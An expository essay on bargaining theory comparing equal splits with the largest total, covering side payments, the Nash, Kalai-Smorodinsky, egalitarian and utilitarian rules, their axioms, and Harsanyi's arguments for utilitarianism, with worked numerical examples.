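# Fair Shares or the Largest Total: How Bargainers Choose, and Whether the Choice Is One of Moral Temperament

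## Where equal shares and the largest total come apart

Two or more parties bargain when several agreements would benefit them all and they have to settle on one. Employers bargain with unions over pay, governments over tariffs, and couples over which house to buy. People commonly judge the results by whether each side gains the same amount, or by whether the combined gain is as large as possible, even if most of it goes to one side. When no agreement meets both standards, sensible people disagree about which to choose. One possible explanation is that some people are inclined by temperament to favor equal shares and others the largest total. Testing that explanation first requires a precise description of the conflict, partly because in many everyday cases a single agreement meets both standards.

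The modern theory begins with the mathematician John Nash, who in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) considered two individuals with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". A bargaining problem arises when several agreements would benefit both parties but the parties rank them differently. If there were only one such agreement, both would accept it.

### Three contracts

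Suppose two people can sign one of three contracts: (50,50), (40,120) or (120,40). The first number in each pair is what the first person gets, and the second is what the second person gets. If they don't agree, both get nothing.

The example comes from a laboratory. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, had 112 people at the University of East Anglia negotiate in changing pairs over this menu and 21 others like it. Each pair had two minutes to chat and click on proposals, and a contract became binding once both had clicked on it. Twenty points bought one pound in the rounds that counted for payment, so (50,50) meant £2.50 each, while (40,120) meant £2 for one person and £6 for the other. (On this menu the pairs divided almost evenly between equal and unequal contracts, so the choice is a live one.)

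| Contract | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50,50) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| (40,120) | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| (120,40) | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A party's payoff is what it gets from an outcome, and the total is the sum of the two payoffs. The bottom row is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any one party can bring about disagreement alone.

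An equal split is an agreement that gives both parties the same gain over the disagreement point. Both fallbacks here are zero, so equal gains mean equal payoffs, and (50,50) is the equal split. If the first person instead had a separate offer worth 20 to fall back on, (50,50) would give that person a gain of 30 and the other a gain of 50, and someone who cares about equal gains would have grounds to object.

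An agreement is Pareto efficient when no other available agreement makes one party better off and neither worse off. The contract (50,50) is Pareto efficient because the first person loses 10 points in a move to (40,120), and the second loses 10 in a move to (120,40). Yet its total is 60 points below the largest available, a shortfall of more than a third. Galeotti and colleagues measure the tension between equal shares and the largest total by dividing what one person would gain from the move by what the other would lose. Here, a gain of 70 divided by a loss of 10 gives a ratio of seven.

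So Pareto efficiency is a weaker requirement than it sounds. It rules out an agreement only when an alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the equal contract offered (30,30), it would fail because both people would do better under either of the unequal ones. At (40,40) it would still fail, but only just, because (40,120) gives the first person the same 40 and the second person 80 more. An agreement with the largest total is always Pareto efficient, but the reverse isn't true. (50,50) is Pareto efficient even though its total is smaller than that of (40,120). Some writers use "efficiency" to mean the largest total, which causes a good deal of confusion. From here on, "efficient" means only Pareto efficient.

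### When a payment removes the conflict

When two people divide a fixed £100, the total is the same whether they split it 50–50 or 90–10, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to object to an equal split. Galeotti and colleagues observe that most bargaining experiments have used a fixed sum of this kind. Equal splits in such experiments therefore don't show what people would do if dividing the money equally reduced the total.

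The conflict also goes away if the parties can pay each other freely. Let them sign (40,120), and let the second person hand 40 to the first. Both end up with 80. Economists call a payment of this sort a side payment, or transfer, and the notation in Chen (2008), in *Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, makes the mechanism plain. Write *v*₁ and *v*₂ for what an outcome brings the two people before any payment, and *t* for the amount that passes from the second to the first. Their final payoffs are

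$$u_1 = v_1 + t, \qquad u_2 = v_2 - t.$$

The payment *t* adds to one party's payoff what it subtracts from the other's, so it doesn't change the total. The parties can choose the outcome with the largest total first and then use *t* to divide that total however they like.

Once payments are possible, (50,50) is no longer efficient, since (80,80) gives each person 30 more. The contract is the same, but payments add alternatives, and efficiency depends on which alternatives are available. Whenever an agreement falls short of the largest total, the bargainers can switch to the outcome with the largest total, compensate whoever loses by the switch, and both end up better off. With free payments, then, an agreement is efficient exactly when its total is the largest available. That is probably why "efficient" came to describe both agreements that can't be improved for everyone and agreements with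 the largest total.

Nash's own example shows the effect on a smaller scale. Bill and Jack each own a few household objects, have no money, and value each object differently. Under Nash's theory, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17. But Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, so including it in the swap benefits Jack but brings the total down from 18, the largest available. If the figures are sums of money and the two can pay cash, Bill keeps the ball, for gains of 14 and 4, and pays Jack 5, so that each gains 9. The payment equalizes their gains without reducing the total. Nash concluded that when money is available, the parties should make the swap with the largest total gain and use a payment to give both the same money profit.

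### Why payments often fail

The easy solution works only if the party who gains most has divisible wealth and is allowed to transfer some of it to the other. Galeotti and colleagues describe two siblings who inherit a house. They can sell it and share the proceeds, or one can keep it and pay the other rent, which will be small because the sibling who keeps the house is short of cash.

With suitable numbers this is exactly the menu of three contracts. Suppose that the house is worth 160 thousand dollars to either sibling as a home, that strangers would pay only 100, and that neither sibling can raise more than 40. Selling gives (50,50). If the second sibling keeps the house and pays 40 to the first, the result is (40,120), and with the roles reversed it is (120,40). A payment of 80 would make it (80,80), and neither of them has 80. The house cannot make up the difference, since nobody can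 hand over a quarter of a house in any useful sense. (If one sibling lives abroad and has no use for the place, one of the unequal contracts drops out, and the other sibling is the only possible winner.)

Banks often won't fill the gap, and the prefatory note to the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act* (2010), a model statute for American states, explains why. Lenders do not accept a partial interest in jointly inherited property as collateral, and poorer heirs, whom the note calls "land rich but cash poor", tend to have little else to pledge.

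American law also changes the disagreement point. Any co-owner, however small their share, can ask a court to partition the property, and if the land holds a single house, the court will often order a sale. Forced auctions are known for prices well below market value, and courts have confirmed sales at a fifth of market value or less. In the many states that allow it, attorneys' fees usually take another ten percent of the price. Siblings who cannot agree therefore still get something, perhaps 30 each where a voluntary sale would have brought them 50 each.

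The statute partly fixes this problem. The Uniform Law Commission's summary, *The Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act*, describes three children who inherit a small farm. Two want to keep it, the third wants cash, and the two cannot afford to buy the third out. Under the Act, when one co-owner asks for partition, the others may buy that person's share at the appraised market value. They have 45 days to decide and another 60 to find the money. For the siblings above, the price would be half of 100, and the outcome would be (110,50) or (50,110). This reaches the full total of 160 and leaves the seller no worse off than after a voluntary sale. The split is far from equal, though, and a buyer with 40 must still find another 10, because the Act creates a right to buy at a fixed price but does not provide credit.

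Sometimes there is enough money to compensate the party who loses out, but the other party cannot openly pay it. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard model of two rival firms that each choose how much to produce, while the price falls as their combined output rises. In one version, the first firm makes the product for 13 a unit and the second for 25. If they compete, they earn profits of 900 and 324. The largest joint profit is 1,521, but reaching it requires the second firm to shut down and earn nothing. With competition as the disagreement point, an equal split of the gains would require the first firm to pay the second 472.5, leaving each firm 148.5 better off than if they competed.

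A firm that pays a competitor to stay closed leaves evidence that the authorities can find, so colluding firms either disguise the payment or do without it. Martin and colleagues cite a Canadian petrol cartel, studied by Clark and Houde, that moved profit between its members by adjusting how long each waited to change its prices. Without a way to transfer profit, the largest total is unrealistic, because one firm would have to agree to earn nothing. In Fischer and Normann's *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (2019), participants acted as two firms with unequal costs and no side payments. Those who could not communicate failed to cooperate at all and ended up at roughly the competitive outcome.

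### Money and utility

The totals so far are in money, or in things priced in money, which is convenient but can mislead. Galeotti and colleagues note that an outcome that is efficient in money may not be efficient in terms of what people prefer. Someone who hates getting less than the other person might prefer (30,30) to (40,120), and for that person the equal contract would not be wasteful.

Economists represent preferences by utility, a number that is higher for outcomes a person prefers more. In the version Nash used, utility also describes how a person ranks gambles, so an even chance of two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. If *u* describes someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Nash set the zero at the disagreement point and left the unit arbitrary.

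The choice of unit for a person's utility is arbitrary, and it affects some comparisons between contracts but not others. If the three contracts list utilities, we can divide all of the second person's numbers by ten without changing that person's preferences. The contracts then read (50,5), (40,12) and (120,4), with totals of 55, 52 and 124. The equal split no longer looks equal, and (40,120), which used to tie for the largest total, now has the smallest. All three remain Pareto efficient, because Pareto efficiency depends only on each person's preferences. Equal or total utility is therefore meaningful only if one person's units are comparable with another's, an assumption that equal or total money doesn't require.

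Money can stand in for utility, as Nash allowed, when each extra pound matters about as much as the one before. This seems reasonable for sums between £2 and £6 but doubtful for an inherited house. The Uniform Law Commission's drafters complain that many courts order a sale after comparing the market value of the whole property with that of its separate parcels. That comparison leaves out the family's ancestral ties to the property and whether someone would be homeless without it. A court could therefore choose the outcome with the largest total in dollars even if the heirs, taken together, like it least.

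### Three questions about one choice

The three contracts raise separate questions about which agreement is right, which one people will reach, and which policy a bargainer should follow. People often shift between these questions, and the shift is easy to miss because the same formula can serve as an answer to each.

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read what he calls a bargaining rule, which takes any bargaining problem and returns one outcome. The rule can be read positively, as a prediction of what the parties will do, or normatively, as the kind of advice an arbitrator gives. The prediction fails if the parties do something else, while the advice is judged by how desirable the agreements are. Even a premise shared by both readings needs a different defence on each. For example, one can expect efficient agreements because rational people will not pass up free gains, or recommend them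 because a society should want its arbitrators to avoid waste. Kıbrıs places Nash on the predictive side. That is mostly right, though in a single paragraph Nash treats his solution both as what two rational people would expect and as the set of "fair bargains".

If nine pairs in ten signed (50,50), that would be excellent grounds for predicting that the tenth pair would too, but it would not prove that equal shares were worth giving up the 60 extra points in (40,120). An arbitrator who believes that (40,120) is the better agreement is not predicting that the parties will sign it, so their refusal would not refute her.

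A policy, by contrast, is a plan for what to propose, accept and refuse, whoever is on the other side. If a woman sincerely believes that the largest total is right and therefore signs any contract worth 160, anyone who learns this will insist on the 120 and leave her with 40. Her policy is exploitable, meaning that it rewards the other side for demanding more than a fair share, even though her view of which agreement is best may be correct. A man who signs only (50,50) can't be exploited this way, but if he meets someone equally stubborn about (120,40), they both get zero, which is neither the largest total nor a fair share worth having. How well either policy does depends on the other bargainers and what they have come to expect, which can't be worked out from the three contracts alone.

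## Four rules for choosing an agreement

Economists have proposed many bargaining rules, but four come up often. The egalitarian rule selects the agreement that gives the parties equal gains, and the utilitarian rule selects the one with the largest total gain. Nash's rule selects the one with the largest product of gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, named after Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

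Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the parties' payoffs under an agreement and *d*₁ and *d*₂ their payoffs if they disagree, so that *x*₁ − *d*₁ is the first party's gain. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the most that each could get from any agreement that leaves neither party worse off than disagreement. Each rule gives every agreement a score and picks the agreement with the highest one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Egalitarian:} &\quad \min(x_1-d_1,\; x_2-d_2)\\
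\text{Utilitarian:} &\quad x_1+x_2\\
\text{Nash:} &\quad (x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)\\
\text{Kalai-Smorodinsky:} &\quad \min\left(\frac{x_1-d_1}{m_1-d_1},\; \frac{x_2-d_2}{m_2-d_2}\right)
\end{aligned}
$$

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, treat all four as welfare functions, which score an outcome using only the payoffs of all the parties. If one sibling nursed their parents for ten years and the other never visited, each rule gives the same answer as it would for any two people with the same payoffs. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this feature of the theory.

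For the three contracts, with the points taken as utilities, the scores are as follows.

| Rule | Score of (50,50) | Score of (40,120) or (120,40) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 50 | 40 | (50,50) |
| Utilitarian | 100 | 160 | Either unequal contract |
| Nash | 2,500 | 4,800 | Either unequal contract |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.42 | 0.33 | (50,50) |

The product in Nash's rule is easier to understand in percentages. A move from (50,50) to (40,120) gives the first person 80% of their earlier payoff and the second 240%. Since 0.8 × 2.4 is more than 1, the product rises. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also uses proportions, but it compares each person's payoff with the most that person could get, which here is 120 for both. The equal contract gives each person 42% of that maximum, while an unequal contract gives one of them 33%.

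The egalitarian rule can give up any amount of total payoff to raise the smaller payoff. If we replace both 120s with 12,000, it still picks (50,50), because the smaller payoff in the unequal contracts is still 40. Despite its name, the rule doesn't always pick equal payoffs. If the equal contract paid (30,30), the rule would favor the unequal ones, because 40 is more than 30. At (40,40) all three would tie, which is why Kıbrıs credits the rule with only a weak form of efficiency. It never picks an agreement when an alternative would make everyone better off, but it may pick one when an alternative would help one party without hurting the other.

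The utilitarian formula has a different gap, which is that it leaves out the disagreement point. If the first person had an outside offer worth 45, (40,120) would still tie for the highest score, even though she would do better to walk away. One fix is to consider only agreements that both parties like at least as much as disagreement.

Both the utilitarian and the Nash rule also leave open who gets the 120, which is most of what the two people would argue about. Nash avoided such ties by letting the parties agree to a lottery, and he says that a fair bargain might leave it to chance who gains in the end. A coin toss between (40,120) and (120,40) is worth an average of 80 to each person. With the toss available, all four rules accept (80,80), although under the utilitarian rule it only ties with the unequal contracts.

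His theory assumes that any such lottery is available. The resulting set of payoffs is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. Xu and Yoshihara (2020) survey how the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules fare without this assumption. Galeotti and colleagues included no lottery among the contracts on their menus, so they applied versions of the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules designed for finite menus.

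### Dividing a resource

With only three contracts, the rules can differ in few ways. Suppose instead that A and B divide a resource, such as a stock of fuel, and A receives a share *s*. A's utility is 60*s*, so every litre is worth the same to A. B's utility is 120√(1 − *s*), which rises quickly at first and then more slowly as B's share grows, so a quarter of the fuel gives B half of the possible 120. If they don't agree, both get zero.

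The egalitarian rule sets 60*s* equal to 120√(1 − *s*). Squaring both sides gives *s*² + 4*s* − 4 = 0, so *s* is about 0.83. The Nash rule maximizes *s*√(1 − *s*), which peaks at *s* = 2/3. The best possible payoffs are 60 and 120, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets *s* equal to √(1 − *s*), and *s* is about 0.62.

The utilitarian rule gives all the fuel to B. As *s* increases, the total changes at the rate

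$$60-\frac{60}{\sqrt{1-s}},$$

which is zero when A has nothing and negative from then on. The first drop of fuel costs B as much as it benefits A, and every later drop costs B more.

| Rule | A's share of the fuel | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 83% | 49.7 | 49.7 | 99.4 |
| Nash | 67% | 40.0 | 69.3 | 109.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62% | 37.1 | 74.2 | 111.2 |
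| Utilitarian | 0% | 0 | 120 | 120 |

A gains nothing by signing at (0,120), so the largest total is a weak prediction of what two self-interested people would do, whatever its merits as advice. With the three contracts, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule favored equality and Nash's rule didn't. Here the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives B more than Nash's rule does, because B's best possible payoff is now twice A's, and giving each person the same proportion of their best payoff gives B twice as much as A.

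### The axioms

To show that his formula was not arbitrary, Nash listed properties that a rule ought to have, called axioms, and then proved that only his formula has them all. The first is efficiency. The second, symmetry, requires that the two parties get the same if their positions are interchangeable. Scale invariance requires that changing the unit or zero of someone's utility not affect which agreement the rule picks. The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that if the parties would choose an agreement from a large menu, they still choose it after some of the other agreements are removed.

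The fuel example illustrates the proof. Scale invariance allows us to divide all of A's utilities by 40 and all of B's by 69.3. Nash's agreement then becomes (1,1), and no other available agreement has a total above 2. We can now construct a larger menu by adding every other pair of payoffs whose total is at most 2. The parties' positions on the larger menu are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency leave only (1,1). The real menu is part of the larger one and contains (1,1), so by independence (1,1) must also be the choice from the real menu.

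Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, found that replacing efficiency with the requirement that each party do better than under disagreement yields the same rule.

In the rescaled units, Nash's agreement has both equal payoffs and the largest total, which helps explain why people describe it as a compromise between the two. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* formalises this claim and the further claim that the compromise leans towards the total. This lean is clear with the three contracts but harder to see with the fuel, where A's 40 is much closer to the egalitarian 49.7 than to the utilitarian zero.

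Most of the controversy concerns independence. If the siblings who can sell their house for (50,50) or let one of them keep it follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, they sell. If the first sibling then moves abroad, (120,40) is no longer possible, and her best possible payoff drops to 50. She would get 80% of that from (40,120), whereas her brother would get only 42% of his best payoff from a sale, so the rule now selects (40,120). The siblings had not chosen (120,40), so by Nash's independence axiom, losing it should not have changed their choice.

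I doubt that an arbitrator would find the switch absurd, though. While (120,40) was available, each sibling could say that a sale meant giving up 70. Afterwards only the brother could say so. (Galeotti and colleagues' bargainers violated the axiom in the same direction.)

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that Nash's rule can make someone worse off when the options improve. In the example with three contracts and a coin toss, everyone gets 80. Adding a fourth contract, (120,75), keeps every old option and doesn't change either person's best possible payoff. But the product of the payoffs is now 9,000, up from 6,400, so Nash's rule picks the new contract, and the second person's payoff falls from 80 to 75. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead picks a lottery with a 64% chance of (120,75) and a 36% chance of (40,120), which is worth 91.2 to each person.

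*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) rules out such losses with an axiom called individual monotonicity. If the options expand while the other party's best possible payoff stays the same, you must not end up with less. The paper replaces Nash's independence axiom with this one, keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and shows that these four axioms also single out one rule.

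The protection has limits. If the first sibling moves back home, (120,40) becomes available again and her brother's payoff falls from 120 to 50. A stronger axiom requires that nobody ever lose when the options expand, even if the best possible payoffs change. On convex problems the egalitarian rule satisfies this axiom, and Kalai proved in 1977 that it is the only rule that does so along with symmetry, weak efficiency and independence of where each person's zero lies. The practical advantage is that neither party has a reason to hide a new option or block an improvement.

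The utilitarian rule fails even the milder monotonicity axiom. Its distinctive advantage is that it gives the same advice before and after uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether two people choose between (50,50) and (40,120) or between (50,50) and (120,40). If they wait for the toss and then follow the egalitarian rule, they will sign (50,50) either way. If they apply that rule today, they will commit to the unequal contract in both cases, because each then expects 80. The utilitarian rule recommends the unequal contracts at both times.

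Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, turned this into two theorems. If a rule is efficient and satisfies a linearity condition (roughly, the timing of the decision makes no difference to what people expect), it must be utilitarian, though it may give more weight to one person's utility than to another's. If a rule is efficient and independent and satisfies a weaker concavity condition (roughly, nobody expects to lose by deciding early), it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. John Harsanyi defended maximizing the sum of utilities on other grounds, arguing that a rational and impartial person would choose it.

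### Doubling one person's numbers

Neither the egalitarian nor the utilitarian rule satisfies scale invariance, which matters a great deal in the fuel example. A's unit of utility is arbitrary, so we can write A's utility as 120*s* instead of 60*s* without changing A's preferences.

The Nash product doubles for every agreement, so the same agreement still has the highest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky choice also stays the same, because A's best possible payoff doubles along with A's other payoffs and the proportions don't change. But the egalitarian equation becomes 120*s* = 120√(1 − *s*), and A's share falls from 83% to 62%. In the old units the outcome is (37.1,74.2). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the same outcome, because both best payoffs are now 120, so equal proportions are equal amounts. Under the utilitarian rule, the total now stops rising when 120 = 60/√(1 − *s*), so A's share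 rises from 0% to 75%, and the outcome in the old units is (45,60).

With the larger numbers, A gains three quarters of the fuel under the utilitarian rule, because fuel given to A now adds more to the total. Under the egalitarian rule, A loses a fifth of the fuel, because A now needs less of it to reach any given gain. If we multiply A's original numbers by ten, the utilitarian rule gives A 99% of the fuel and the egalitarian rule gives A 18%.

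Suppose the resource is a painkiller rather than fuel, and the tenfold increase is real because A is in agony and B has a headache. The egalitarian rule would then give A less than a fifth of the medicine. It equalizes gains over the disagreement point, and A needs very few doses to match B's gain because each dose helps A so much. People who want equality usually mean equality in how well off everyone ends up, not in how much each person gains.

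Both rules therefore require comparing A's units with B's, which economists call an interpersonal comparison of utility. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley, 1967) distinguishes two purposes of such comparisons in negotiation, finding the largest total and sharing the proceeds equitably. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes utilities as meaningless numbers under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, but as having a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay, under the egalitarian and utilitarian rules.

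### What could make utilities comparable

Willingness to pay is the easiest basis to observe, but it also reflects existing wealth. A rich person may pay more to avoid a short walk than a poor person can pay for a week's food. If utility means willingness to pay, the largest total can require spending the poor person's food money to spare the rich person the walk.

Another approach is to set each person's utility at 0 for disagreement and 1 for their best possible outcome. In those units, the egalitarian rule becomes the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. But this scaling treats everyone's best outcome as equally valuable, so someone with a mild interest in the matter counts as much as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

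A third basis is ordinary judgment about people's lives. A doctor who treats a broken leg before a sprained finger is comparing two people's suffering, and few would call the comparison meaningless. Such judgments are imprecise, and some cases are harder, but the utilitarian and egalitarian rules often need only a rough comparison. Dishonesty is a bigger problem for bargainers. As the doubled numbers show, A benefits from exaggerating under the utilitarian rule and from understating under the egalitarian rule, and B cannot directly check A's claims.

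Shapley suggests that bargaining tests how strongly people feel, since they must decide "not only what they want but how badly they want it". That seems right but incomplete. Bargaining most directly tests how much someone will risk for a better deal, and people can be bold without needing anything very badly.

### What the scale-free rules give up

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid these difficulties, which makes them attractive when the parties distrust each other's accounts of their needs. But their results can't depend on need at all. In the painkiller case, A's share stays at 67% or 62% whether A is in agony or barely uncomfortable.

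*Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, questions the standard textbook view that these rules compare nothing between persons. Nash's rule compares people's willingness to risk disagreement. Suppose that the first person insists on (50,50) and the second on (40,120). The first would accept up to a 20% risk of ending with nothing to get 50 instead of a sure 40, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. The second would accept up to a 58% risk to get 120 instead of a sure 50. Nash's rule always selects the proposal of whoever would accept the larger risk. A probability means the same thing for everyone, so this comparison needs no common unit of satisfaction.

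However, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules generally favor the opponent of a more risk-averse bargainer, as Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981. Bargainers can therefore gain by seeming less cautious than they are. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating the tariff it will charge on European imports while it joins the European Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are neutral towards risk, both rules set the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule lowers the tariff to 1/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule lowers it to 0.38.

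Nash's rule is quite believable as a prediction, since poor people often settle for less because they can't risk a breakdown in negotiations. It is much less attractive as advice to an arbitrator, who would have to give the poorer party less because they had less to fall back on.

Scale invariance also restricts which other axioms a rule can satisfy. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence, but it fails monotonicity. A rule that satisfies the first three must therefore give up either independence, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does, or monotonicity, as Nash's does. Rachmilevitch points out in later work that the egalitarian rule satisfies every requirement on his list except scale invariance, so a bargainer who is willing to compare gains between people can have both independence and monotonicity.

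## The case for the largest total

Someone who knows that she will get the 40 has an obvious reason to refuse (40,120). The economist John Harsanyi asked which contract she would choose if she didn't know which of the two people she would be. He concluded that she would choose the one with the largest total, and he soon reached the same conclusion without assuming this ignorance.

### An equal chance of being anyone

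Harsanyi gave the first version of the argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), he illustrated it with a wealthy man who prefers capitalism because socialism would make him a minor official. This is a personal preference, but the man would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of occupying every position in either.

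Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) spell out the premises in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The premises concern prospects, which are possible outcomes, each with a probability.

1. One prospect is at least as good as another exactly when a rational and sympathetic observer, with an equal chance of taking anyone's place, would like it at least as much.
2. The observer is rational in the sense of expected utility theory, so she ranks prospects by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
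3. The observer is sympathetic. If she had to take one particular person's place, with that person's tastes, she would rank prospects by how good they are for that person.

The conclusion is that one prospect is better than another exactly when the sum of people's expected utilities, on suitably chosen scales, is higher.

If the points in the three contracts are utilities on a common scale, (50,50) gives the observer 50 whoever she turns out to be, while (40,120) gives her an even chance of 40 or 120, which averages 80. With two people, her average is always half the total, so she ranks contracts by their totals.

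The 1953 paper left out the third premise, which stops the observer from imposing her own tastes. Harsanyi's example is a student dormitory that serves a lot of fish. Whether the menu is fair depends on how much the students like fish, not on how much the observer does.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, dispensed with the observer. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises of this second argument, the aggregation theorem, in terms of what is better for each person and better overall:

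1. The overall ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory.
2. So does the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Economists call the third premise *ex ante* Pareto because it applies to people's prospects before the outcome is known. Together, the three premises imply that the overall ranking orders prospects by the expected sum of people's utilities, provided we choose a suitable unit for each person's utility.

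Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, which they give with apples and strawberries, works just as well with the contracts. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives (40,120) and tails gives (0,0). In the second, heads gives (40,0) and tails gives (0,120). Either way, the first person has an even chance of 40 or nothing, and the second has an even chance of 120 or nothing. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. If *W* is the overall utility of an outcome, with *W*(0,0) set at zero, then

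$$\tfrac12 W(40,120)=\tfrac12 W(40,0)+\tfrac12 W(0,120),$$

and doubling both sides shows that *W*(40,120) is the sum of two parts, one for each person. When only the first person's payoff varies, the overall ranking has to follow hers, so her part is a constant *a* times her utility. The second person's part is likewise a constant *b* times his. Hence

$$W(x_1,x_2)=a\,x_1+b\,x_2.$$

The proof assumes that we can combine people's outcomes freely, so that (40,0) makes sense even though no contract offers it. Harsanyi didn't state this assumption explicitly until 1992.

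The theorem leaves *a* and *b* open, so Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes the results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules. If we add that (40,120) and (120,40) are equally good, because they differ only in who gets what, then *a* and *b* must be equal. Even without that assumption, the equal contract beats (40,120) only if the first person's utility counts more than seven times as much as the second's, and it beats (120,40) only if the second's counts more than seven times as much as the first's. These conditions can't both hold, so no positive weights make (50,50) the best of the three.

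The two coin tosses suggest an objection to the theorem. The first gives both people something or both nothing, while the second always gives something to one and nothing to the other. A person who thinks equality valuable in itself may prefer the first toss, and Greaves acknowledges that this is a principled reason to reject *ex ante* Pareto. Utilitarians answer that neither person has any reason to prefer it, so it is hard to say for whose sake we should. Relaxing the Pareto premise slightly wouldn't help the critic much, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations still yield something close to a weighted sum.

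### When either party may get the 120

Neither theorem gives a self-interested person a reason to sign for 40, but a real chance of being in either position does. Suppose two people meet many times, choose from the same menu each time, and are equally likely to get the larger share whenever the contract is unequal. Each gets 50 points per meeting if they always sign (50,50), but an average of 80 if they always sign an unequal contract.

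An average of 80 isn't as good as a sure 80 for someone who dislikes risk. Economists often describe this dislike by a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, using the utility function

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

or the logarithm of *x* when γ is 1. The coefficient measures how quickly extra points lose their value. At 1, an extra point is worth half as much to someone who has twice as many points already; at 2 it is worth a quarter as much, and at 4 a sixteenth.

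| Relative risk aversion | Sure payoff worth as much as an even chance of 40 or 120 | Chance of the 120 needed to match a sure 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 69.3 | 20.3% |
| 2 | 60 | 30% |
| 3 | 53.7 | 40.5% |
| 4 | 49.8 | 50.7% |

A person prefers the equal contract only when the coefficient is close to 4 or higher. With a coefficient of 3, she still values the gamble at more than 50 points, even though an extra point matters 27 times as much to her at 40 points as at 120.

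The table probably overstates the appeal of (50,50), because it treats the payoff as everything the person has. Someone with a coefficient of 4 and savings of 1,000 points would value the gamble at about 77. Repetition also makes the gamble more attractive. Over ten independent meetings, she would finish below 500 only if she were on the better side at most once, which happens about 1% of the time. If only the final total matters to her, she values the series at about 75.6 per meeting, even with a coefficient of 4 and no savings. This requires that she can carry points over from good meetings to bad ones. If each payoff is a week's food that won't keep, she faces a separate gamble every week, and the table applies unchanged.

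### Coin tosses and taking turns

Two people who meet only once can toss a coin to choose between the two unequal contracts, which gives each of them an average of 80. If they meet regularly, they can alternate between the contracts instead, which guarantees each of them that average after every second meeting. Both people can therefore have equal prospects even though each contract is unequal.

A coin toss works only if the loser then signs. Before the toss, both people prefer it to (50,50), unless they are extremely averse to risk. Afterwards, the loser would gain 10 points by refusing the result and holding out for the equal contract. The pair therefore needs a binding promise, or a reputation worth more than 10 points to the loser.

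Taking turns depends on the bargainers meeting again. The person who accepts 40 today is counting on 120 next time. If her partner keeps his word, she can expect to gain more this way than from equal contracts at both meetings, as long as the chance of a second meeting is above one in seven. But her partner must then accept 40 when he could insist on 50, and if a third meeting is unlikely, his only reason to do so is his conscience.

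Neither method can equalize prospects if every unequal contract favors the same person. This happens when (120,40) is unavailable, as it was after one of the siblings who inherited the house moved abroad. A lottery that picks (40,120) with probability *p* and (50,50) otherwise gives the first person an expected 50 − 10*p* and the second 50 + 70*p*. These are equal only when *p* is zero, which means always signing (50,50). With a lopsided menu such as (40,120) and (100,50), a weighted coin can equalize prospects. If it picks the first contract 38% of the time, each person expects about 77, but the expected total is about 154 instead of the 160 they would get by always signing the first.

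A toss can also fail when the parties disagree about the odds. If each sibling is convinced that a pending survey will favor their side, both may want to stake the house on it, although at least one must be wrong. Greaves cites Mongin and d'Aspremont's objection that people's tastes deserve deference but their factual beliefs do not. The Pareto premise is much more convincing when both people agree that the coin is fair.

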